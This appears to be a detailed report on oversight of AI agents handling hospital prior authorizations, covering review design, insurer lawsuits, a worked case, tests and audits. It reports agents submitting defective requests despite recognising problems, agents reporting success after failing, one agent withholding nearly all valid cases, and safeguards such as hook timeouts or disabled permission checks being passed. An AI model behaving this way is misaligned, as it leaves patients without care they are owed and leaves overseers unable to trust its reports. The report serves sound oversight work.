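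The real loss could be larger, since difficult cases probably take longest and so expire most often. Automatic approval also lets a busy manager clear the queue by ignoring it, and the record will not contain the name of anyone who approved the loss. The argument is weaker for the $40 claim, where one more reminder may cost more than the mistake. If many such cases expire without harm, the hospital should stop pausing them.

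Some software lets an action proceed when a check times out, unless the developer changes a setting. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can attach a small program called a hook that checks each action first. According to Anthropic, if a hook that runs a command or calls a web address times out, the action still goes on to the normal permission process. A mistyped file path has the same effect, because the hook never runs. Setting `onFailure` to "block" makes both kinds of hook block the action instead. Hooks written as functions in the agent kit already block the action when they time out. A team can find out which behavior it has by removing the hook's file on a test system and letting the agent try a forbidden action.

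When a payer doesn't respond in time, the law sometimes treats the request as decided. Under the Medicare Advantage regulations, a plan's failure to give timely notice of its decision counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal. Some state laws instead treat the request as approved. The hospital's software should therefore also keep a timer for each pended request and, when the timer runs out, show the exception owner the rule for that payer and state.

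If a specialist answers after a pause has expired, the software should add the answer to the case record and pass it to the current owner, who can use the specialist's reasoning in a new decision. The software should not carry out a late approval automatically, because the case may have a new owner or the short appeal may already be with the payer.

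## Making specialist review more than a formality

A pause helps only if the specialist examines the case before answering. The worked examples for the cost test assumed that review corrects 80% of the agent's errors (r = 0.8). If a tired nurse approves whatever the agent proposes, r falls toward zero, but the hospital still pays for the nurse's time and the case is still delayed.

### Why reviewers miss errors

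Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. A nurse makes an error of commission by approving a request for the wrong knee because the agent drafted it that way, and an error of omission by overlooking a lapsed insurance policy because the agent did not flag it.

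Alert fatigue has a different cause. When most warnings turn out not to matter, people stop reading them closely and miss the few that do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among programmers who must approve a coding agent's actions. The two problems can combine. After a long run of correct drafts, a reviewer may trust the next one and also be too tired to check it carefully.

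Experiments differ widely on how strong automation bias is. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, so the study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice and does not predict results with a real product.

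Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were harder to mislead. They judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper divides the 38 by all 560 assessments to get a bias rate of 7%. Because that total includes assessments where the AI was right, the experts followed wrong advice more than 7% of the time when they received it.

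Reviewers of language-model output have had mixed results too. In the randomized trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant invented information. The cardiologists caught most of it, and the model and cardiologist together made fewer errors overall. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model was wrong. Training may help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training cut the odds of bias by about 91%, though it tested only 20 radiology residents on written cases.

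Some of the disagreement probably comes from who took part in the studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own. A hospital's nurses and coders may therefore do better than the worst figures, but most of this research concerns diagnosis and medical images, so the hospital has to measure r on its own cases.

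### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code asks users for permission before many actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic sees the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the requests are probably safe.

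We can't tell from the approval rate alone which explanation is right. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%, but a careless reviewer who rejected 30 requests at random would have the same approval rate and catch only about one of the errors. The figure for plans is just as ambiguous, since users may read plans more carefully or plans may need changes more often.

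An approval rate becomes informative once someone has measured the error rate separately. If an audit finds that 8% of requests are wrong and reviewers reject 3%, they are missing five of every eight errors even if every rejection was justified.

A more direct test is to plant errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which judges each command, blocked 937 (89%).

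Anthropic sells the product and used this study to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and might have been more careful if they had. Even so, the decline over a session is a warning to any hospital that sends its nurses dozens of similar requests in a row.

### Rapid review at Cigna and UnitedHealth

Two lawsuits against US insurers concern how much of a decision a clinician must make after software proposes an answer. Neither tool is a language-model agent.

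Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether Cigna's policy accepts the diagnosis on a claim for that procedure. Claims that fail go to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can deny them. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

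Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors review the codes and the coverage policy before they sign off. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". But if the count of 60,000 is right, the exact time per claim hardly matters, because even at one minute each that doctor would have needed 1,000 hours, more than the 744 hours in a 31-day month.

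UnitedHealth's nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving the hospital, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a "90% error rate", as quoted in AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. Potter, an advocate who writes critically about insurers, explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about whether the other 99,800 denials were correct.

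Potter also cites reporting on internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's prediction, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. Under such a target, employees who recognized a bad prediction would still have had a reason to follow it. Automation bias would not explain those decisions, and training staff to spot errors would not have removed the pressure.

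| | Cigna, PxDx | UnitedHealth, nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegation | Software denied claims and doctors only signed off | Software took the place of physicians in denying care |
| Company's position | Medical directors reviewed the claims | The tool does not make coverage decisions |
| Claims dismissed | Those for the denied benefits themselves | Several state-law claims that federal law overrides |
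| Claims continuing | Breach of fiduciary duty; unfair competition under California law | Breach of contract and of the duty of good faith |
| Still undecided | What the doctors actually reviewed | Whether the tool made coverage decisions |
| Next steps in the latest filings | Class-certification brief due October 29, 2026; Cigna's response due January 11, 2027 (proposed dates) | Class-certification motion due December 31, 2026; ready for trial around December 6, 2027 |

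Cigna's plan documents promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not interpret this promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Because the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, it had to accept the plaintiffs' description of Cigna's PxDx system as true, so the ruling is not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. The judge did look at evidence on one point and found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 24, 2026, the date of the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

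The UnitedHealth case also depends on a promise, since the company's plan documents mentioned decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated March 9, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and oversaw nH Predict, but not the source code. According to a 2024 Senate report cited in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the tool's developer, naviHealth, in 2019. The timing does not prove that the tool caused the increase. In August the two sides were still arguing over a new defense that UnitedHealth wanted to add, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets the trial timetable.

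Whatever the outcome, a payer that promises members a clinician's decision should record what the clinician examined, because a signature alone does not show this.

### What the specialist should see

The review packet is the screen or document on which the specialist decides a paused case. For the mismatched knee, it might contain the following:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which knee should the authorization request name? |
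| Passage for the left | Surgeon's order, October 5: "replacement, left knee" (link to page) |
| Passage for the right | Imaging report, October 1: "severe joint damage, right knee" (link to page) |
| Rule | KNEE-REPLACEMENT, version 4, in force since July 1, 2026; selected by the date of the request |
| Deadline | Noon on October 9, because the payer may take seven days and the operation is on October 21 |
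| If "left" | The software sends the request as drafted; if this is wrong, the payer authorizes the wrong operation |
| If "right" | The surgeon has to correct the order before the request goes out |
| If "cannot tell" | The nurse calls the surgeon and the case stays paused |
| Not read by the agent | Clinic notes of September 12 and September 28 |

The packet's question is about the knee because a reviewer can answer "Approve this request?" without looking at either document. The two passages should appear side by side on the screen in their original words, because a summary by the agent could hide the contradiction that caused the pause.

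Research on AI explanations supports showing reviewers the source text. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people over-rely on AI, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A reviewer can check a quoted line with a link in seconds, while checking three paragraphs of the agent's reasoning could take longer than reading the chart. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

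The choices should also take equal effort, and none should be selected in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. If approval takes one click and a correction means filling in a form, the software encourages approval.

The last row of the packet lists the documents the agent did not open. An agent that missed a document will also leave it out of the evidence it presents, so the nurse could reason correctly from what is on the screen and still reach the wrong answer. Ordinary code can produce this list by comparing the chart with the log of what the agent opened.

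### Before or after the agent's recommendation

A specialist can see the agent's recommendation from the start or give an independent answer first. Showing the recommendation first is faster, especially for a long document such as an appeal letter, and most recommendations may be right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made a correct decision far more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below what the professionals achieved without AI.

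*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, because the pathologists who abandoned 38 correct judgments had all made their own estimates first. A 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both versions improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so the evidence does not justify requiring an independent judgment in every case.

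The software can reasonably ask for the specialist's answer before showing the recommendation when the action is irreversible, the sum is large or a payer's agent proposes a denial, and show the recommendation immediately in routine cases. If a specialist who answered first sees a different recommendation, they either keep their answer or change it and give a reason. The hospital then has a record of every change and can later count how many were improvements. For an appeal letter, the physician can answer the one medical question the appeal depends on before editing the draft.

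### Remedies for superficial review

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better-chosen pauses | Testers caught fewer planted commands as requests accumulated; false alarms lead people to ignore a tool | Errors in cases that no longer pause |
| Required reasons | Indirect: automation bias appears to vary with accountability | Staff can paste the same sentence each time |
| Seeded test cases | They measure the catch rate directly | They take up review time |
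| Second review | Mostly reasoning about independent errors | Doubles the cost; both reviewers may trust the same bad summary |
| Workload limits | Time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger, though not more frequent | Needs more staff or fewer cases |

Reducing the number of pauses should come first, because it takes little work and makes the other remedies easier. If one trigger has paused 300 cases and specialists changed none of them, the rule owner can plant errors to test whether specialists catch them. If they do, the 300 approvals were probably justified and the trigger can be narrower. When several pauses in one case concern the same draft, the software can combine them into a single review. Otherwise, staff who consider the requests excessive may find a way around them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen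 not to be asked again about shell commands, which run directly on the computer.

A required reason is useful if someone can check it. "Reviewed and agreed" gives a checker nothing to verify, while "surgeon confirmed the right knee by phone at 2:10 p.m." can be compared with the call log. In cases where a mistake would be serious, the software should require a reason for approvals as well as rejections, because requiring one only for rejections makes it easier to approve.

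Seeded test cases are invented or altered cases with a known error, which the software mixes in with real ones. Their submission step must be disabled so that nothing reaches a payer, just as the planted commands in the coding study could never run. A small number of seeded cases gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 80% of 25 seeded errors, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 8. Staff should know that seeded cases exist, and managers should use the results to improve the packet and the workload before judging individuals.

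The value of a second review depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors and the first reviewer catches 80. An equally good, fully independent second reviewer would catch 16 of the remaining 20. If both reviewers rely on the same misleading summary, the second might catch only five. The second reviewer should work from the source documents without seeing the first reviewer's answer, and the hospital should reserve second reviews for its highest-stakes decisions.

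A workload limit has to cover both the reviewer's available hours and the number of similar cases they review in a row. Software can flag decisions made faster than anyone could read the packet. A compulsory waiting time is less useful, because a reviewer can leave the screen open and do something else. When a reviewer reaches the workload limit, the agent has to take fewer cases, and the reviewer does not take the blame for errors that nobody had time to find.

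### The case against adding a person

Review can also add nothing or make results worse. The planted-command study is the strongest evidence of this. Its human testers blocked only six dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 while interrupting 1,053 people. In medicine, a trial cited by *AI Consilium* found that doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. Each review also takes time and can introduce a new error, and the cost test includes both.

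These results justify replacing some reviews with automatic checks, but not removing all of them. A program can recognize a clearly dangerous command more easily than a doubtful diagnosis, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the cardiology trial, expert oversight reduced errors. Laws that reserve medical denials for clinicians apply regardless of how accurate the software is.

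A specialist is most useful when they can obtain information that the agent lacks. If two documents disagree about which knee the surgeon intends to operate on, a second model can't determine the answer from them, but a nurse can call the surgeon and ask. Where a specialist would only reread what the agent has already read, the hospital should test its specialists and an automatic check on the same set of deliberately planted errors. Unless the law requires a person, it can then use whichever catches more errors for the time and money spent.

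## One case followed through, and how to test and audit the controls

### A spinal operation, from draft to return

This case is invented. A hospital has scheduled a patient with a Medicare Advantage plan for a $42,000 spinal operation on April 8, 2026. Version 3 of the payer's policy requires six weeks of physical therapy first. The payer applies whichever version is in force on the date of service. On Friday, March 27, the hospital's agent reads the chart and drafts the authorization request.

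The surgeon's note gives eight weeks of therapy, but the therapist's records show five. The patient qualifies under only one of these figures, so the software blocks the request and pauses the case. M. Castellan, the lead authorization nurse, who has the authority to decide the case, accepts ownership of it that afternoon. The payer may take seven days to answer, so the request has to go out by March 31 to be sure of an answer before the day of the operation. Castellan phones the therapist's office, which finds that its records are incomplete and promises a corrected copy on April 2.

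On March 30 the payer publishes version 4 of the policy, effective April 1, which adds a requirement for an MRI from the six months before the operation. The hospital's rule owner approves the new version and records it the same day. At noon on March 31 the time limit on the pause expires. The software doesn't send the request, and it warns the surgeon that the operation date is at risk.

The corrected record arrives on April 2 and confirms seven weeks of therapy. Castellan decides that the patient meets the therapy requirement. The software then runs the resume check, which looks up the policy again before anything leaves the hospital. For an operation on April 8, the rule source now returns version 4, which requires an MRI from October 8, 2025, or later. The patient's only scan is from August 20, so the case goes back to Castellan.

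| Field | March 27: pause | March 30: new policy | March 31: time limit | April 2: corrected record | April 2: resume check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Paused | Paused | Paused, date at risk | Decided, not sent | Returned to owner |
| Owner | M. Castellan | M. Castellan | M. Castellan |
| Weeks of therapy | 8 or 5 | 8 or 5 | 8 or 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Latest version in the store | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
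| Version applied to the case | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MRI of August 20 | Not required | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Too old |
| Next action | Get the therapy dates | Get the therapy dates | Wait for the corrected record | Run the resume check | Arrange a new MRI |

A new scan on April 3 would be too late to keep the surgery date, because the payer could take until April 10 to answer a standard request sent that day. The surgeon can postpone the operation or, if the patient's condition justifies it, ask for an urgent decision within 72 hours. If the date changes, the software has to look up the policy again for the new date.

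The record also shows a weakness in this hospital's software. Version 4 was in the store on March 30, but the software did not compare it with the cases already waiting. A search that day would have found the old MRI three days earlier. If a new scan had been done by April 2, the complete request could have gone out as soon as the therapist's record arrived. The payer's limit would then have ended on April 9, and the surgeon might have needed to move the operation by only a day or two.

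### The same case without each control

Suppose the hospital keeps the payer's policy as a single page in the agent's handbook instead of in a versioned rule source. If nobody has updated the page by April 2, the agent sends the request without a recent MRI and the payer denies it. If someone replaces the page on March 30, the agent demands a scan that the payer doesn't require for another patient, whose operation is on March 31. An auditor who reads the new page in May will also wonder why nobody asked about the MRI on March 27.

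Without an owner, the case enters a shared queue on a Friday afternoon. Each nurse can see it, but nobody phones the therapist's office, so the office never looks for the missing visits. The software may send its March 31 warning to the same queue. The hospital could then discover on April 8, with the patient already there, that it never requested authorization.

Without a pause point, the agent has to choose a number. If it chooses eight weeks and sends the request on March 27, the payer could still approve it by April 3, because the patient really had seven weeks and version 3 requires six. But the request contains a false number that the therapist's records contradict. The operation also falls under version 4, which gives the payer a reason to dispute the $42,000 claim afterwards. If the agent chooses five weeks, it drops a request for a patient who qualifies.

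Removing only the resume check causes the damage that is hardest to notice. Castellan resolves the contradiction correctly, but the software sends the March 27 draft, which meets every condition of a policy that no longer applies. The payer's denial may arrive as late as April 9.

Without the check, the hospital would have to give the agent the new policy and rely on it to notice the MRI date. The agent could then fail through what *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls "state drift", in which an agent has the current fact in its input but acts on an outdated version. Better retrieval doesn't help, because the agent already has the information. Stanford Medicine describes a similar task in HealthAdminBench, in which the agent handles an order for a feeding pump. A required evaluation in the chart is more than six months old, so the agent should stop and document why.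 Many agents read the date and continued anyway, and some tried to fax the incomplete paperwork.

*Hard to Halt* measured this tendency on simulated authorization requests for genetic sequencing, using 836 synthetic patient records, some with defects that should have stopped the request. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, working through a browser, submitted nearly all the defective requests. Given the records outside the browser task, Gemini 3 Pro identified 91% of the problems. These models are about a year old, but Gemini's failure to stop for problems it could recognize is a good reason to put the MRI date in a code gate.

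### Five acceptance tests

The hospital can turn the case into tests that the software must pass before launch and after every change to the model, the workflow or the rule source. The tests need a simulated payer. *Autonomous Browser Agents in the Enterprise* explains that insurers' portals have no test version and that nobody can submit fake authorizations to try out a change. Prasad and Campbell, who wrote it, work for Silna Health, whose agents submit authorizations for clinics.

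| Test | What the team does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an old decision | Recalculates the results of March 27 and April 2 from the stored facts, limiting the rule source to what it held at each time | March 27 gives version 3 and a therapy conflict; April 2 gives version 4 and an outdated MRI |
| Change a rule mid-case | Pauses two copies of the case, with operations on March 31 and April 8 and seven weeks of therapy confirmed in both; publishes version 4; resumes both | The software sends the first under version 3 and returns the second to its owner under version 4 |
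| Remove the owner | Deactivates Castellan's account during the pause, then the deputy's | The case moves to the deputy and then to the duty director, with the same deadline; the agent starts no new case of this kind |
| Seed a contradiction | Adds conflicting therapy dates to some copies of a valid case and leaves other copies unchanged | Every altered copy pauses and displays both passages; every unchanged copy goes through |
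| Restart during submission | Stops the program just before it sends the request, after the payer accepts it but before the software saves the reply, and after the save | The payer has exactly one request each time, and the case record has its reference number |

The team should check these conditions in the databases of the workflow and the simulated payer, because an agent can report success when it has failed. Vudathala (2026) builds a test system on this principle in *Agentic AI Reliability*. Bedi and colleagues applied it in HealthAdminBench, where 1,177 of the 1,698 checks query the state of the portals directly.

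In the first test, the software takes the model's original reading of the chart from the case record and reruns the lookup and the gates on it, so the model doesn't have to write the same words again. If the result differs from the original, either the record is incomplete or someone has changed a stored version.

In the second test, the March 31 operation matters as much as the April 8 one, because software that always applies the newest policy would correctly stop the later operation and show its fault only on the earlier one. A real rule change also changes the right answers to some existing tests. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which describes a testing tool for agents, recommends that owners review those changes together with the policy version and examples of what has become valid and what remains invalid. The team can run the old and new expectations side by side for a while. The paper also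 warns against letting unexpected behavior update the expected result automatically, since the test would then approve the agent's mistake.

Contradictions are the hardest to test because their wording varies. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 400 synthetic episodes, in which otherwise identical cases contained complete, missing, outdated, contradictory or late information. The largest model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the complete cases but only 78% of the contradictory ones. Two smaller models handled 91% and 94% of outdated summaries correctly but almost no contradictions. One author wrote the reference answers and no clinician reviewed them, so comparisons between versions of a case are more reliable than any single score.

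Zheng and colleagues also tried keyword rules that flagged contradictions, missing facts and warning signs. The rules reduced missed escalations in the benchmark. In a separate test, they matched all 30 trigger phrases but none of the paraphrases. A hospital that always seeds the same sentence could therefore approve a detector that works only on that sentence. The test set should include "eight weeks of PT", "two months with the physio" and a table of visit dates.

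The unchanged copies guard against an agent that passes by stopping everything. *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) extended the *Hard to Halt* simulation to 23 kinds of defect, including contradictions between a note and the record. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly stopped 64% of the defective cases but also withheld 38 of the 39 valid ones. Arora and Liu ran two other agents three times each on the same 180 cases. The overall scores barely changed, but 19 cases switched between success and failure for one agent and 24 for the other. Testers should therefore run each seeded case several times and count one miss as a failure.

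The restart test has to cover the submission, because saved progress alone doesn't prevent a duplicate. Prasad and Campbell's system, for example, repeats only the step that a crash interrupted, but that step could be the submission. When the payer can't tell whether it already has the request, the test instead passes only if the case pauses and the simulated payer receives no second request.

### Four audit measures

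Acceptance tests cover situations that someone anticipated, so after launch the hospital needs to measure what happens to its real cases. The examples below are invented.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions citing the right version | Decisions that cite the version in force ÷ all decisions | 1,960 ÷ 2,000 = 98% |
| Exceptions without an owner | Open exceptions that no active owner has accepted ÷ all open exceptions | 3 ÷ 60 = 5% |
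| Age of paused cases | Current time − time of the first pause | Median 1 day, 90th percentile 4 days, oldest 19 days |
| Errors among cases that did not pause | Errors in a random sample ÷ cases in the sample | 6 ÷ 300 = 2% |

For the first measure, code repeats the rule source's two-date query for every decision, using what the store held at the time. A decision that cites no version counts as a failure. The hospital should also run the query using what the store holds today, because a different answer means the case may need review.

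Some version errors are harmless. WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, is a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to evaluate authorization requests for certain services. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) lists four versions in a year. The third clarified the time frame for decisions, among other things, while the fourth made only minor wording changes. A decision in May that cites the third version is out of date but probably correct. The audit should still count it, because the same fault could lead to a wrong decision next time. It should report separately how many decisions would have been different under the current version.

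The count of unowned exceptions depends on when it is taken. An exception that opens at 5 p.m. on Friday and gets an owner at 8 a.m. on Monday goes 63 hours without one, but a count at 9 a.m. on Monday misses it. A better measure is the hours that exceptions spent without an owner divided by the total hours they were open.

The hospital should report the age of the oldest case and the number of cases past their deadlines alongside the average age, which can hide the one case that has waited 19 days. These figures should cover open cases, not only closed ones. The clock must also keep running when a case returns to its owner. If it restarted in the spinal case, the record would show an age of zero on April 2 for a patient who had been waiting since March 27.

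A dispute over WISeR shows why it matters which interval is measured. CMS told Congress that decisions took one to about three days. In a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), lawmakers object that this seems to cover only the vendor's decision time, not the time until the physician receives the answer. The vendor's decision time also leaves out any extra trips patients make. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent 10 hours on the road for one spinal injection because he learned about the new approval only after he had arrived.

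### Why the last measure needs a random sample

People routinely look at paused cases, but they see an unpaused case only if something such as a denial or complaint draws attention to it, and the ones they see this way aren't typical. A payer also denies some correct requests and accepts some wrong ones. Even a successful appeal is weak evidence of an error because, as Humana notes in its published figures, a reversal may result from new information or a change in the patient's condition.

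Automatic scores have the same limitation. Prasad and Campbell's software rates how directly an agent reached its goal and sends the lowest-scoring sessions to a person. This is a good way to find errors, but an agent that goes directly to its goal and enters the wrong number of weeks still gets a high score. Suppose 10,000 cases in a month don't pause, and reviewers find 20 errors in the 200 with the lowest scores. The hospital can't reliably infer the error rate in the other 9,800 from that 10%. If a random sample of 300 from all 10,000 contains six errors, the hospital can estimate about 200 errors for the month, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 400.

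Software should draw the sample, giving every unpaused case a known chance of selection. The reviewer should work from the source documents without seeing the agent's conclusion. The sample must include cases where the agent decided to do nothing, because a wrongly abandoned appeal leaves no submission to review.

A sample without errors doesn't prove that the agent makes none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is

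(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 cases,

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Zero errors in 300 cases is therefore compatible with about 100 errors among the month's 10,000. When a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect, medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the sample size. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases without an error. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an exact formula over this shortcut, and the formula also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 300 error-free cases rises to about 1.5%.

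The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 30 of the 300 sampled cases are operations and none of them contains an error, the true error rate for operations could still be nearly 10%. A hospital that worries most about $42,000 cases should sample them separately and at a higher rate.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how thorough the search was before they accept a count of zero. If seeded cases show that the reviewers catch 80% of errors, the limit for 300 clean cases is about 1.25% instead of 1%.

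According to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026), a provider can become exempt from the WISeR pilot's reviews if CMS's vendors approve 90% of at least 10 requests, so nine approvals out of 10 are enough. A provider whose requests meet the criteria only 80% of the time would get nine or more approvals in 38% of samples of 10. A hospital that stops pausing a class of cases after ten good results takes the same risk of relying on a small sample.

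Payne's *Procedural Intelligence v1.3* suggests that fewer than 1% of an agent's actions should exceed its risk limits, but offers no measurements to support that number. A hospital would have to check about 300 randomly selected actions and find no violations before it could claim to meet the target.

### What deployments have reported

Published results from agents in daily use seldom match these four measures, and most come from the organization that built or sells the agent.

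Silna Health's *Beyond the Agent* describes work very close to the spinal case. Silna's browser agents handle nearly half of its prior authorizations. On the first portal it automated, Silna reports "over 90% completion and accuracy", which combines two measures in one number. Silna sends a set percentage of submissions to specialists, who mark errors as minor or major and correct them. If it selects those submissions at random, it already has the data for the fourth measure, but the post gives no error rates from the reviews. Silna plans to reduce the percentage as results come in, and it would need large samples to justify a very low one.

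*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes Polaris, a set of agents that telephone patients. Polaris's developers found no error in 99.9% of connected calls and classified the remaining errors as harmless. Between June and August 2025, the share of calls that needed a person, either immediately or within 24 hours, fell from 3.40% to 0.77%. This drop could mean that the agents improved or that they missed more of the calls that needed a person. Errors by the escalation component also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%, which favors the first explanation. Both error figures depend on how well the developers' own checks detect errors.

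*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) provides the most useful result, though it comes from outside healthcare. Domain experts continued to review a customer-support agent after its launch and recorded errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations (12.07%). In an earlier controlled comparison, the error rate was 9.3% with the agent and 25.9% in the control group. According to the study, the mix of customers and the review samples may have differed, so the increase after launch doesn't prove that the agent got worse. During the comparison, experts found critical errors in only 0.7% of 722 conversation segments (95% interval, 0.3% to 1.6%). A hospital should also grade its errors by severity, because a single error rate doesn't distinguish an irrelevant question from a serious mistake.

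*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) covered about 7,000 checks that a model made on 200 applications, and found that 76% needed no manual review. That figure includes wrong answers that a reader could recognize immediately, such as a misplaced digit, so it is not an accuracy rate. The study separated these obvious mistakes from missed errors, false alarms and files the model could not read.

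Other reports concern speed. MedCity News' *Ochsner Health Scales AI Tool After Its Cuts Prior Authorization Time* (2025) reports that a medication authorization takes four to five minutes at Ochsner, a Louisiana-based health system. Virtix Health, one of the pilot's vendors, reports in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that its average turnaround fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. Neither number measures how many decisions were right.

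Medicare scores the accuracy of WISeR's vendors. CMS bases their pay on how much spending their denials avert and reduces it if they miss standards for accuracy and timeliness. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot and released about 1,000 pages (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). According to EFF, low quality scores reduce a vendor's payment by only 5% to 10%. Two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and CMS required one of them, Virtix, to submit a corrective action plan. To find out how many of the denials were wrong, someone independent of the vendors would have to review a random sample of both denials and approvals.

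Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*, reported on December 4 that Humana and Ochsner are testing AI that largely automates authorization requests from within Ochsner's medical records. Humana is already talking with other interested health systems. Because the payer and the provider are working together, they could produce better evidence by comparing the chart, the request, the policy version and the final decision for a random sample of cases, which neither could easily do alone.
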